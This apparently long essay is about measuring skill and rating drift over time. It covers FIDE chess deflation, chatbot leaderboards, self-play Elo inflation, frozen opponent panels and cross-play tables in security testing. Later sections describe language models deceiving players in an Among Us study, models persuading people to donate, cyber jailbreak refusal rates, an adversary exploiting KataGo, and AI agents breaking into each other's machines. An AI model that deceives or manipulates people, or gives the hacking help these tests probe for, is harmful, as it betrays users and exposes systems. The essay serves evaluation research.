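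Regan and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, the average error per move in whole tournaments. They grouped tournaments from 1971 onwards by the players' average rating. Within each group the error stayed roughly level over the years, except that in tournaments averaging above 2650 it fell somewhat after 1990, which again suggests slight deflation.

For their remaining evidence, Regan and colleagues modelled the number N of players rated at least 2203 with the equation dN/dt = aN − bN², which biologists use for animal populations with limited food. In this model, N grows quickly at first and then levels off. The curve fitted the FIDE lists closely, with a ceiling of about 22,250 players, so they saw no need for inflation to explain the growing number of masters. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the moves, because the equation has three adjustable numbers and would fit many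 smooth curves, including one distorted by rating drift.

### Two objections to using a chess program as judge

Average error depends on how difficult the positions are. A player who steers towards quiet positions has fewer chances to go wrong, so they will look more accurate than an equally strong player who seeks complications. Regan and colleagues accept that the raw average has this flaw. The IPR reduces the problem by considering all the alternatives in each position and then comparing every player on the same set of positions. However, it assumes that a player's s and c are the same in easy and difficult positions, and it does not reward setting the opponent hard problems.

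The IPR is also unreliable for single events. Anatoly Karpov's was 2569 at the Linares tournament in 1993 and 2917 there a year later, while Garry Kasparov's fell from 2813 to 2481. A test for drift uses thousands of moves by many players, so such swings largely average out.

The other objection is that modern players train with chess programs. They may choose the moves a program rates highest because they have memorised them or learned to prefer similar moves, so a program would overrate these players. If so, the IPRs for 2006–2009 are too high and could hide real inflation. Leaving out the first eight moves removes only part of this effect, because grandmasters often prepare much further. Regan and colleagues reply that they are measuring the quality of the moves played, wherever they came from. That answers whether today's players deserve their ratings, but not whether they could find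 the moves unaided.

The two earlier periods in the table give a better answer, because programs can have had little influence on how people played then. No program beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Between those periods, IPR changed by 10 points or less at all four ratings with data. This is evidence against large inflation before the early 1990s, but the objection still applies to the comparison with 2006–2009. Rybka's limited strength is a second problem. Regan and Haworth estimated it at 2650 to 2700 at this depth, so Rybka must have marked some of the best players' good moves as errors. An auditor can test for both problems by repeating the analysis with a stronger program of a different design.

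IPRs and result-based ratings can disagree greatly about past players because IPRs measure the quality of a player's moves, while result-based ratings measure success against contemporaries. *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (Regan, 2023) notes that Sonas's historical ratings put Paul Morphy, the leading player of the 1850s, well above 2700, while Morphy's moves earn an IPR below 2500. Sonas's rating is high because Morphy thoroughly beat his contemporaries, most of whom had even lower IPRs.

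### Deflation at FIDE and the 2024 correction

The historical comparison ended in 2009 and covered only players rated 2200 or more. FIDE's main problem arose later, among lower-rated players. FIDE had reduced the minimum rating in steps from 2200 to 1000, and large numbers of young players joined. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), Sonas called the result a "deflation engine".

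From 2010 to 2013, players who entered in the 1100s gained an average of 22 points over their next 15 games, so they had entered underrated. Players who entered above 2000 lost points, and the two effects roughly cancelled. From 2015, entry ratings between 1000 and 1199 became the most common, and far too few overrated players entered to balance them. The underrated newcomers took points from established players, who then became underrated themselves and took points from their next opponents.

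Sonas's main evidence was that favourites scored less than their ratings predicted. Over five years of games, players with a 200-point lead were expected to score 76 percent but scored 68 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 131 points. Improving juniors and declining older players could have caused this. Sonas (2023) therefore repeated the test in the supplemental report to *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, using only games between players aged 20 to 38, whose results on average matched their ratings. Among those rated below 2000, players about 190 points behind scored 34 percent, which corresponds to a gap of 117 points. Sonas estimated that the 1,000 points between ratings of 1000 and 2000 represented 600 points of actual strength.

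These results show that the ratings were too spread out, but not which end had moved. Sonas's calculation assumes that ratings above 2000 were accurate. If ratings near 1000 were accurate instead, players at 2000 would be overrated by 400 points, and the expected score in every game would be the same.

Regan's measurements of move quality help to choose between these explanations. Among players rated above 2000, the rate of agreement with a program rises in nearly a straight line with rating. Players rated near 1000 agree with the program more often than an extension of this line predicts, as if their ratings should be 335 to 400 points higher. This supports Sonas if the line should be straight. Regan had less data on weaker players, because databases preserve few of their games, and thought any correction from 200 to 400 points was open to debate.

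Regan also pointed out that favourites score somewhat less than their ratings predict even when a rating system works properly, because some of them owe their high ratings to luck. The pandemic also distorted the data from 2021 to 2023, since many juniors had improved at home while their ratings did not change. When Regan raised young players' ratings to allow for this, the average adjusted rating at a tournament in Astana was 2341 and the average IPR was 2347. Regan wanted Sonas's figures for those years recalculated with such adjustments.

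Sonas argued that deflation had also reached the masters. The number of players rated 2200 or more stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 every January from 2010, while the lower ranks grew greatly. The number rated 2600 or more fell from 269 in November 2020 to 234 in October 2023. However, Regan and colleagues' population model had predicted the flat count at 2200 without any drift. That count could mean that no more people are reaching master strength, or that more are reaching it while the scale deflates. Measuring the IPRs of players rated 2200 in 2010 and in 2023 would distinguish these explanations.

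FIDE made its correction on 1 March 2024, when it gave every player rated below 2000 an extra 0.4 × (2000 − rating) points, so 1500 became 1700 and 1000 became 1400. According to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), this changed about 350,000 ratings. FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400 and began counting two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents in each newcomer's first rating, which raises very low first ratings. In Sonas's simulations, the bonus removed about two-thirds of the favourites' shortfall. However, it also made earlier ratings below 2000 not directly comparable with later ones, so an auditor has to convert the earlier ratings with 800 + 0.6 × rating first.

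The data since then don't yet show whether deflation has stopped. *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, from Ghita's newsletter vladchess, found that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, and interpreted this as continued deflation. But about 3,500 new players joined each month. In a pool of 528,000, newcomers who average 150 points below everyone else would lower the mean by one point a month even if the scale had not drifted. The cut-off for the top 1 percent also fell, but a growing pool has more players in its top 1 percent, which lowers the cut-off even without deflation.

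Another common statistic, the average rating of players above a fixed cutoff, can stay steady even when ratings drift. Howard reports that the average for players rated 2205 or above has stayed roughly constant since the early 1980s. But anyone who falls below 2205 drops out of that average, so it would barely change even if many masters lost points.

### Programming contests

The contest site Codeforces automatically corrects its ratings for inflation, but the ratings still don't show a gain shared by all users. Yao found that after ChatGPT's release, among users with no record in the top in-person contests, those whose practice looked one standard deviation more AI-assisted gained about 18 fewer rating points. Because the ratings are relative, these users may have learned less, or they may have learned as much as before while others learned more.

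Batty's ratings for TopCoder, which ran programming contests from 2001 to 2024, show that contest results are weak evidence of the overall level of skill. Batty first gave every newcomer 1200 points, then tried an entry rating that rose each year, reasoning that newcomers had more past problems to practise on. The change raised the median rating from 1564 to 2257 but reduced the average error in predicting contest ranks by only 0.2 percent, so the results give little reason to prefer either version. Batty acknowledges this and calls the chosen rate of increase one plausible solution among several.

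Scores at the in-person International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) can rise when everyone improves, but the problems change every year, so scores can also rise because the problems are easier. To separate the two effects, an organiser could give one year's problems, under the same time limit, to contestants from the following year who haven't seen them.

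### Chatbot ratings

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, rates chatbots by popular vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and picks the better one, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings. The prompts and voters change even when the chatbots have not been updated.

Suppose model A wins 70 percent of votes against model B on programming prompts and 40 percent on casual conversation. If half the prompts are about programming, A wins 55 percent overall and leads by 35 rating points. If the share of programming prompts falls to a fifth, A wins 46 percent and trails by 28 points, although neither model has changed. The gap can also shift when the mix of voters changes, for example between those who check whether the code runs and those who prefer the longer answer.

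Adding a model to the pool can also change the rating gap between two existing models. Suppose A and B split their votes evenly, so they have equal ratings. The site then adds model C, which loses 75 percent of its votes against A and 60 percent against B. If each pair receives the same number of votes, the best-fitting ratings now put A 36 points above B. If the votes fitted the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, adding C would not change the gap. But real votes reflect many kinds of prompts and tastes, so a single rating per model can't reproduce every matchup, and the fitted gap depends on which other models are in the pool.

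A chatbot's rating can therefore change from one month to the next for reasons unrelated to its ability. An evaluator can separate these causes by refitting the ratings using only the models present in both months and giving each type of prompt the same weight in both. If the gap between two supposedly unchanged models still moves by more than chance would explain, then probably either the voters have changed or a company has altered a model without renaming it.

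### A checklist for auditing a rating series

1. List every change to entry ratings, K, floors, caps and bonuses, with its date. Convert ratings across each break, or don't compare them.

2. Draw up the account of points for each year. Entrants' points, leavers' points and points created by the rules should add up to the change in the total. If leavers regularly take out more than they brought in, look for deflation.

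3. Follow newcomers through their first 15 or so games. An average gain well above zero means that they enter underrated.

4. Compare expected and actual scores at several rating gaps, using only established players whose skill is likely to be stable. If favourites fall short, the ratings are too spread out, but this test can't show which end is wrong.

5. Work out what share of games connects the different groups in the pool, such as countries, age groups or model families. Where few games do, estimate each group's offset from those games alone.

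6. Take samples of play from at least two periods, from competitors with the same rating, and judge them all by one fixed standard. For chess this can be one program at one depth. For other tasks it can be an unchanged problem set or a panel that doesn't know which period the work came from.

7. Repeat step 6 with a different judge, and check whether either judge favours competitors who trained with it or with something similar.

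8. Report the drift in points per year, with a margin of error and the range of ratings it covers. The FIDE scale held steady above 2200 up to 2009 and went wrong below 2000 afterwards, so a single figure for the whole list would have been misleading.

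## Rating self-play systems against fixed opponents

Improvement is much easier to measure in programs than in chess players, because a developer can save a program and run exactly the same copy years later. But self-play games are the wrong games for measuring improvement, because they can overstate or understate it.

The win rate against the current opponent can stay near 50 percent while a system improves, as it did for the two chess programs described at the start. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Go on a small 9×9 board. The networks began with random moves and eventually beat a professional player. When three of the strongest played themselves, their win rate still averaged 49 percent.

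A rating that adds up the gains from one generation to the next can climb even when the system has not improved.

### How a rating can climb without progress

Suppose a developer has each new version play its predecessor, converts the score into Elo points and adds them to the predecessor's rating. A score of 55 percent adds 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45) ≈ 35 points. Many developers also use a gate, replacing the current version only if the candidate reaches a set score in a test match, commonly 55 percent over 400 games.

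A candidate that is no stronger than the current version passes this gate about one time in forty. It wins 200 of the 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so the 220 wins it needs are two standard deviations above the average. Candidates that pass by luck score nearly 56 percent on average, so each one adds about 40 points to the rating. If training stalls and the developer tests 1,000 equally strong candidates, about 25 will pass and the rating will rise by about 1,000 points. A lead of that size implies that the last version would score 99.7 percent against the first, when it would actually score 50 percent.

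The gate also exaggerates real gains. A candidate that is 10 points stronger has a true score of 51.4 percent and passes about one time in twelve. Candidates that pass score about 56 percent in the test match and add about 42 points to the rating, so the rating grows four times as fast as the program's strength. The developer can remove this error by playing a second match after the gate and counting only those games.

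A second match doesn't help if each version has only learned to beat the one before it. Suppose training cycles through three styles, and each scores 60 percent against the style it replaced. Every promotion adds 70 points, so after 30 promotions the rating has risen by about 2,100, even though the program plays exactly as it did at the start.

Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, matched each newly promoted network only with its predecessor. Morandin and colleagues write that people believe such matches inflate Elo ratings, especially when combined with a gate. They did not measure the inflation in Leela Zero, but they avoided the method in their own project. Each of their networks played others from the same training run that were 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 generations away. Every fourth network also played a slowly changing panel of 16, and every third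 played its counterpart in a separate training run. About 1,000 networks met in 13,000 pairings, usually of 30 games or more. Morandin and colleagues then found the ratings that made all the results most likely, with the random network fixed at zero.

Matches between versions more than one generation apart reveal a cycle. In the example with three styles, a program scores 50 percent against the version three generations back and 40 percent against the version two generations back. With SAI's schedule of matches within a run, the best-fitting ratings would fall by about 2 points per generation instead of rising by 70.

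The wider set of matches also let Morandin and colleagues see that their second run had lost some of its progress around generation 200, possibly because they had upgraded the program during training. A sum of gated gains can't show such a loss, since every promotion adds at least 35 points. At the end of the run, however, the newest networks had mostly played weaker ones, and their ratings looked inflated.

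### The cross-play table

A cross-play table shows how each version of one side does against each version of the other. Bader-Natal and Pollack's *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* credits the idea to Cliff and Miller's 1995 work on the Red Queen. The table below shows program A's percentage scores against program B when each gains 100 Elo points with every version.

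| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50 | 36 | 24 | 15 |
| A2 | 64 | 50 | 36 | 24 |
| A3 | 76 | 64 | 50 | 36 |
| A4 | 85 | 76 | 64 | 50 |

Versions of the same age meet on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and every score there is 50 percent, which is the Red Queen effect. The first column shows A's progress, because A's score against the same opponent, B1, rises from 50 to 85 percent. Bader-Natal and Pollack state that two entries are comparable only if one side is the same in both. For example, A2 scores 64 percent against B1 and A3 scores 64 percent against B2, but this does not mean that A2 and A3 are equally strong.

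If neither program had improved, every entry would be 50. If both had gone through the cycle of three styles, the first column would be 50, 60, 40, 50. The diagonal would be the same in all three cases, so an evaluator who records only matches between contemporaries can't tell which one occurred.

A full table takes a lot of computation. With 100 versions on each side it has 10,000 entries, but keeping every tenth version cuts this to 100. An evaluator can also keep only the most recent versions, but may then miss cycles longer than the period they cover. For a quicker check, Bader-Natal and Pollack compare how the newest version and the oldest saved one do against all the saved opponents. They also criticise the usual practice of saving only the best member of each generation, because the best member can keep improving while the rest of the population gets worse, and the table won't show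 that decline.

### Local, historical and global progress

The computer scientist Thomas Miconi distinguished three kinds of progress in such contests. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is against earlier ones, and global progress is against all possible ones. Simione and Nolfi (2019) note that a population can make progress against its competitors for a long time without making global progress.

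An evaluator can measure historical progress by playing a new version of a program against saved earlier versions. Nobody can test a program against all possible opponents, but an evaluator can estimate global progress using opponents from separate training runs, because the program has never played them.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, used both tests on simulated robots. Predators tried to touch their prey as quickly as possible in an arena three metres square, and the prey, which could drive slightly faster, tried to stay free. Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four training methods, running each ten times. Three drew training opponents from an archive of past champions. The fourth, called Generalist, trained candidates against ten opponents at a time, then tested them against the whole opposing population of 80 and kept only those that did better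 than existing robots.

When robots from different stages of training played each other, all four methods showed historical progress overall, but only Generalist improved at every stage. The others sometimes got worse. Nolfi and Pagliuca then had the 40 best predators play the 40 best prey, so nearly all the opponents were unfamiliar. The Generalist predators averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 (no capture) to 1 (instant capture), while predators from the other methods averaged between 0.28 and 0.42. The Generalist prey also did best.

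Even the strong robots had weaknesses. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey, but when one prey moved back and forth, the predator spun in place without catching it. A single failure like this hardly changes an average over 40 opponents.

A program can also improve against its earlier versions while remaining very bad at the game. Zhou and Riis rated each new version of their Nim program by playing it against all its predecessors. With seven heaps, the rating rose until about the 420th round of training, so later versions did beat earlier ones. Yet the program's evaluations of positions were no better than guessing, and its choice of moves was hardly better than random.

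### Building a panel of frozen opponents

A frozen opponent is one that the evaluator keeps unchanged, with its version and settings recorded, so that later systems can play against it. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) gives an example from simulated badminton. Ding saved 30 versions of a program during training and had saved versions play 200 rallies against each of the 30. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, though some did badly against particular older styles.

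Ding also compared two ways of training by testing both groups of programs against the same frozen opponents, which put their ratings on one scale. Programs that trained mainly against the newest versions stopped improving after about 3 million steps. Programs that switched at that point to a wider range of past opponents kept improving until about 5 or 6 million steps. Ding repeated the comparison in five separate runs.

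An evaluator can use the following procedure.

1. Save versions at regular intervals, along with everything that affects their play, such as search depth, thinking time, prompts and tools. If gains come from multiplying the amount of computation, the intervals should grow in the same way. Jones spaced the saved versions like this and took about 21 from the longest training runs.

2. Choose the panel before seeing the results. Include old versions, programs from separate training runs and at least one program of a different design. The current version should score between about 10 and 90 percent against most of them.

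3. Play the games under fixed settings, with half of them on each side. Morandin and colleagues' strong networks scored 75 percent as White and 23 percent as Black against themselves, so an uneven split would have produced a large false difference.

4. Fit one set of Bradley-Terry ratings to all the results, and give one frozen opponent the same rating in every fit. This opponent is the anchor, which puts ratings from different years on one scale. Replay some games between frozen opponents each time. If the gap between two of them has changed by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed.

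5. Compare the ratings with the actual scores against each opponent, and publish both.

6. Train a new opponent specifically to beat the latest version, and report its score separately, along with the amount of training it received.

Suppose the panel has three frozen opponents, rated 0, 200 and 400. In January a program scores 76, 50 and 24 percent against them, which gives it a rating of 200. In June the new version scores 91, 76 and 50 percent, so it has gained 200 points against each opponent and its rating is 400. If it had instead scored 91, 76 and 24 percent, its rating would be about 320, which would hide its lack of progress against the strongest opponent.

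With 200 rallies per pairing, Ding's scores near 50 percent had a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, or nearly 50 Elo points. Ding therefore relied on large differences across many opponents and drew no conclusions from small differences between neighbouring versions.

### Perfect play as a zero point

The zero point for ratings against a panel of fixed opponents is usually arbitrary. A rating of 400 means 400 points above some old program, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. In Hex, MoHex's perfect play provides a better zero point.

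Jones trained about 200 networks, saved 2,800 versions of them and played 1,024 games between each pair of versions, half with each colour. These games determined the differences between the versions' ratings. To find how far the versions were from perfect play, Jones had the top ones play MoHex. The best did as well as MoHex, so more training could not raise their ratings.

The highest possible score against MoHex is 50 percent. In Hex, two players each try to build a connection across the board, and the player who moves first always wins with perfect play. A program can therefore match MoHex by winning every game in which it moves first. The games in which it moves second don't help measure its skill, because every program loses them.

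Matching a perfect player from the usual starting position also doesn't prove that a program plays every position well. Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in any position. Their five-heap Nim program gave the winning first move a 97.9 percent probability. In a later position, it gave 97.4 percent to a losing move and failed to find the only winning one after more than four million simulated continuations. Where a perfect player or an exact formula exists, the evaluator should therefore also test a random sample of positions and count the correct moves.

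### When the panel gives the wrong answer

When programs beat each other in a cycle, a single rating per player can't represent the results, so a program's rating depends on which opponents are in the panel. Suppose a program scores 60 percent against one style of opponent and 40 percent against another. Its average is 56 percent against a panel with eight opponents of the first style and two of the second, and 44 percent with those numbers swapped. Adding several similar versions from one training run can shift the average in the same way. The evaluator can limit this by averaging within each family of opponents before averaging across families, but the individual scores are more informative than any average.

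**Panels that become too weak.** As a program improves, it wins nearly every game against the old panel, and the results no longer separate good versions from better ones. This is called saturation. With 400 games, the standard error of the estimated Elo gap between the program and the panel is 17 points at a score of 50 percent, 51 points at 97 percent and 87 points at 99 percent. If the program wins all 400, the evaluator can conclude that it is probably at least 850 points ahead, but cannot put an upper limit on the lead.

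In some games, a handicap can keep a strong system from winning almost every game against a fixed opponent. Morandin and colleagues' three strong networks won 97 percent of their games against the weakest of three test opponents. When that opponent received six extra points, they won 64 percent, which left room to measure further improvement. This worked because the networks had trained with many different point bonuses. Other programs may handle a handicap badly for reasons unrelated to their strength in normal games.

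An evaluator who adds stronger frozen opponents has to play them against the old ones to link the scales, and each link adds error. If neighbouring panels of opponents are 200 points apart and are linked by 400 games, each link has a standard error of about 20 points. After five links the standard error is about 45 points, so a rating far from the anchor is less certain than one close to it.

Strong chess programs draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. If one program wins 3 games, loses 1 and draws 96 against another, it scores 51 percent. That is a lead of only 7 Elo points, even though it won three of the four decisive games. As both programs approach perfect play, the remaining differences in skill produce fewer wins, so their ratings get closer.

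Tournament organisers often start such games from positions that favour one side, and let each program play both sides. Suppose the stronger program wins 40 and draws 10 of its 50 games from the better side, while the weaker program wins 30 and draws 20 of its own 50. The stronger program now scores 55 percent overall and leads by 35 Elo points. Only the openings have changed, not the programs, so an evaluator should never compare ratings based on different sets of openings. Reducing the thinking time can also produce fewer draws, but the games then measure a slightly different skill.

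**Opponents trained to find weaknesses.** A program can beat every member of a varied panel and still lose to an opponent that nobody thought to include. Zhou and Riis mention the case of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained an opponent only to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of their games even when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. The opponent, which amateur players could beat easily, won by steering KataGo into a rare kind of position that KataGo misjudged.

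KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the special opponent, and the special opponent beats KataGo, so the results form a cycle. A score of 97 percent would put the special opponent about 600 Elo points above KataGo, which makes no sense as a measure of general skill at Go. KataGo's high rating is still a good guide to its results against ordinary players, but not against someone looking for a weakness.

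In game theory, exploitability is how much a player can lose against the best possible response to its strategy. An opponent trained to beat a program gives only a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If the opponent fails to win, the program may be sound, or the search for weaknesses may have been too short. The evaluator should therefore report how much training the opponent received and keep that amount the same when testing later versions.

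### A deception rating and a count of donations

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used Elo ratings to measure how well language models deceive. In the game of the same name, two impostors hide among five crewmates. The crewmates complete tasks and vote to remove suspects, while the impostors kill crewmates and try to avoid suspicion. The study ran 2,054 games with 18 models popular in April 2025 and assigned models to players at random.

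Every model began with a Deception Elo of 1500. After each game, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso updated the impostors' ratings by the usual Elo rule with K = 32, using the crewmates' average rating as the opponent's. For example, an impostor rated 1600 against crewmates averaging 1500 has an expected score of 0.64, so it gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat. Each model also had a separate Detection Elo for its games as a crewmate.

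Golechha and Garriga-Alonso describe Deception Elo as an "unbounded" measure and expect the game to stay useful after fixed tests become too easy. The rating does have no maximum, and the game can keep distinguishing between models as they improve. But the rating is relative, so a new tournament next year could produce much the same ratings if models had improved equally at deceiving and at spotting deception.

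The rating also depends on more than deception. Impostors win if 50 steps pass before the crewmates finish, so they can win because the crewmates are slow. Both impostors receive the same result, so a poor deceiver gains points from a good partner. Random assignment evens out the partners over many games, but the average model played only about 230 games as an impostor. That sample size alone gives a standard error of more than 20 Elo points.

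Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's main finding was that models trained extensively with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, were further ahead at deceiving than at detecting deception. Team size may explain part of this difference. One crewmate in five usually has less influence on the result than one impostor in two, so Detection Elo would vary less between models even if their ability to detect deception varied as much as their ability to deceive. An evaluator could check this by giving all five crewmate places to one model and both impostor places to another.

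The same set-up would let the evaluator track progress by freezing several teams of crewmates and having each new model play the impostors against them. If the impostors' win rate stays at 45 percent against current crewmates from one year to the next, but rises from 45 to 75 percent against the frozen teams, they have improved, though not only at deception. The frozen teams should use models with downloadable weights, such as the Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 models that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested, because companies withdraw or change the models they run on their own servers.

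*Lies We Can See* (2026), which introduces a three-dimensional version of Among Us, cites earlier work by Milkowski and Weninger that found models playing the game mostly equivocate and seldom lie outright. Counting lies would therefore be a poor substitute for games against fixed opponents. It would be better to count how often a frozen team votes out an innocent crewmate.

Persuasion is easier to measure on an outside scale, because an evaluator can count what people do afterwards. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional fundraisers, or a chatbot that discussed an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated conversation, Claude raised the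 average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

The AI was therefore more than three times as effective. That ratio is a relative score, and it is quite uncertain because the fundraisers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The amounts in pence are much closer to an absolute measure. If the AI and the fundraisers both improved by 10 pence, both amounts would show it, whereas a contest that recorded only who raised more might show no change. The scale has a maximum, because nobody can give more than £1, and it measures only the immediate effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

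The AI's settings matter as much here as in a board game. In separate experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues' AI normally wrote almost 300 words per message and replied in under a second. It beat coached expert debaters by 4.1 percentage points. When it had to write messages about as long as theirs and take as long to reply, its lead disappeared. A later study that allowed longer messages could find a larger effect without any improvement in the model.

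An evaluator can freeze every part of this test except the people. The unrelated conversation corrects for changes in general generosity, but people may also learn to resist persuasion by AI. An evaluator who repeats the experiment with a newer model should also rerun Claude Opus 4.6 with its original instructions. If the old model now raises donations by only 15 pence, people have probably become harder to persuade. A new model that raises them by 21 pence is then more persuasive than the old one, even though its result matches the old model's original score.

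## Separating attack from defence in security tests

The success rate of an attack depends on both the attacker and the defence, so a single rate can't show which of them has changed. An evaluator who has saved last year's versions can find out by running four tests instead of one. Suppose the old and new attackers each try to break into a network protected first by the old defence and then by the new one, and succeed at these rates:

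| | Old defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 40% | 13% |
| New attacker | 75% | 40% |

Testing each year's attacker only against the same year's defence would give 40 percent both times. The other two results show that the attacker has become much better at breaking into the old network, and that the new defence stops most of the old attacker's attempts. This is a cross-play table, like the one for self-play programs, with two versions of the attacker and two of the defence.

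To compare the two gains, the evaluator converts each success rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Against the old defence, the attacker's success rate rose from 40 to 75 percent, or from −0.41 to 1.10 in log-odds, a gain of about 1.5. The new defence cut the old attacker's success rate from 40 to 13 percent, or from −0.41 to −1.90 in log-odds, so the defence also gained about 1.5. Percentage points would be misleading because the new attacker leads the old one by 35 points against the old defence and by 27 against the new one, although its gain in log-odds is the same in both cases.

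The calculation assumes that

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

where a is the attacker's strength and d is the defence's. This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with one unit of log-odds equal to 174 Elo points, so each side gained about 260 points. The two tests between contemporaries can't show how much either side gained. A third test separates the two gains, and the fourth checks whether the formula fits. If the new attacker had succeeded only 20 percent of the time against the new defence, its gain there would have been 0.5 instead of 1.5. Perhaps it had learned a trick that works on old networks and that the new defence blocks. The evaluator should then report both gains, because no single number describes the attacker's progress.

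The standard error of a log-odds figure from n runs is 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 100 runs per cell, the attacker's gain of 1.5 has a standard error of 0.31, so the true gain is probably between 0.9 and 2.1. With 10 runs per cell, the standard error is almost 1.0, so even a gain this large could be due to chance.

The table leads to the following procedure.

1. Save both sides. The attacking model needs the same records as any frozen opponent. For the defence, save a copy of the network, its software versions, its detection rules and any model that helps to run it.

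2. Decide what counts as success before running anything.

3. Run the new attacker against the old defence and the old attacker against the new defence. An evaluator who tracks dangerous capabilities and can afford only one extra test should usually choose the first, although the harm an attacker can do may also depend on how far defences have improved.

4. Repeat some runs of the old attacker against the old defence, to check that the test conditions haven't changed.

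5. Record the budget for each run in tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), hours and money, along with the number of attempts, any internet access and any human help.

6. Publish every cell with its number of runs.

Comparing two attackers at an equal budget instead of per run can reverse their ranking. Suppose one attacker succeeds in 50 percent of runs at $100 each, and another in 20 percent of runs at $10 each. For $100 the second attacker gets ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and failures don't alert anyone, at least one succeeds 89 percent of the time.

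Evaluators can also hold the attack fixed and change the defence. OpenAI reports that on its set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to elicit forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If every request that a model didn't refuse counts as a successful attack, the success rate fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, and the defence gained 2.0 in log-odds. That gain applies only to the requests in the set, and real attackers can write new ones. Some developers instead report how many hours experts needed to defeat a model's safeguards, but that number depends on both the safeguards and the testers.

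### Contests between identical agents

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams of AI agents on the training platform Hack The Box. The teams received identical vulnerable computers. On each team, one agent tried to break into the opponent's machine while another repaired the team's own. A team could earn 300 points by capturing flags, which are hidden files that prove an attacker got in, and 200 by keeping its services running.

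Wins and losses in these matches are very weak evidence of skill at attacking. Twelve matches were draws, and in nine of those neither team captured a flag or lost any points for downtime. Balassone and colleagues attribute 3 of the 11 wins to captured flags, but in two of those three, each team captured one flag and the winner was the team that had kept its services running.

The success rates for each task are more useful. They cover all 46 machines, two per match.

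| Result | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets into the machine | 28.3% | 17.3–42.5% |
| The defender patches at least one flaw | 54.3% | 40.2–67.8% |
| The defender patches a flaw and keeps every service available | 23.9% | 13.9–37.9% |
| The defender does both and nobody gets in | 15.2% | 7.6–28.2% |

By the loosest definition of success, defence worked almost twice as often as attack, and chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in fifty. The advantage disappeared once the defender had to keep its services available. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points for the disruption.

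Forty-six machines are too few to establish the near-parity between attack and defence that Balassone and colleagues see in the two stricter comparisons. The attack rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 points above the strictest defence rate to 4 points below it. The rates also measure different tasks. An attacker had to find a flaw and exploit it within 15 minutes, while a defender started with full control of its machine and needed only one repair to count as having patched. A longer time limit could raise the attack rate without any change in the agents.

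Patching also did not clearly keep attackers out. In the published match results, attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines where the defender had patched something (32 percent) and 5 of the 21 where it had not (24 percent). Some attackers may have got in before the patch or through a different flaw. Flaws that are easy to find also help both sides, because the defender can patch them and the attacker can exploit them. To measure a patch's effect, an evaluator should attack the same machine with and without it.

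All the agents ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the matches fill only one cell of the two-by-two table and can't show progress from one model to the next. To measure the attacker's gain, an evaluator would have the later model attack machines that Sonnet 4 defends. With 46 machines in each test, the attack rate would have to rise from 28 to about 50 percent to be two standard errors higher. The evaluator would also have to prevent human help or keep it constant, because people sometimes redirected the agents in 2025.

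Repeats of the same match also gave different results. When the same model played both sides on a machine called Illogical, the first match ended in a 100–100 draw and the second in a 50–0 win.

### One defender against ten attackers

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) held a defender fixed and changed the attacker. CAGE Challenge 4 is a simulated company network in which a team of trained programs defends against a scripted attacker. The defenders lose points when users lose work or can't reach a service, and when the attacker completes a damaging action. Scores are therefore negative, and a team that does nothing scores about −6,593.

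Researchers often use a defender called KEEP as a baseline because its developers released it publicly. It averaged −187 against the attacker supplied with the challenge. Rice and colleagues then wrote a harsher attacker, Wrecker, which seizes full control of machines faster, spends more of its time doing damage and keeps returning to machines it already controls. The same version of KEEP scored −1,116 against Wrecker and between −99 and −206 against eight other attackers.

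A new defender that scored −600 against Wrecker would therefore be much better than KEEP, even though −600 looks far worse than KEEP's published score. The gap between two defenders also depends on the attacker, so it isn't a fixed measure of how much better one is than the other. H-MARL Expert, a second public defender, led KEEP by 51 points against the supplied attacker and by 273 against Wrecker.

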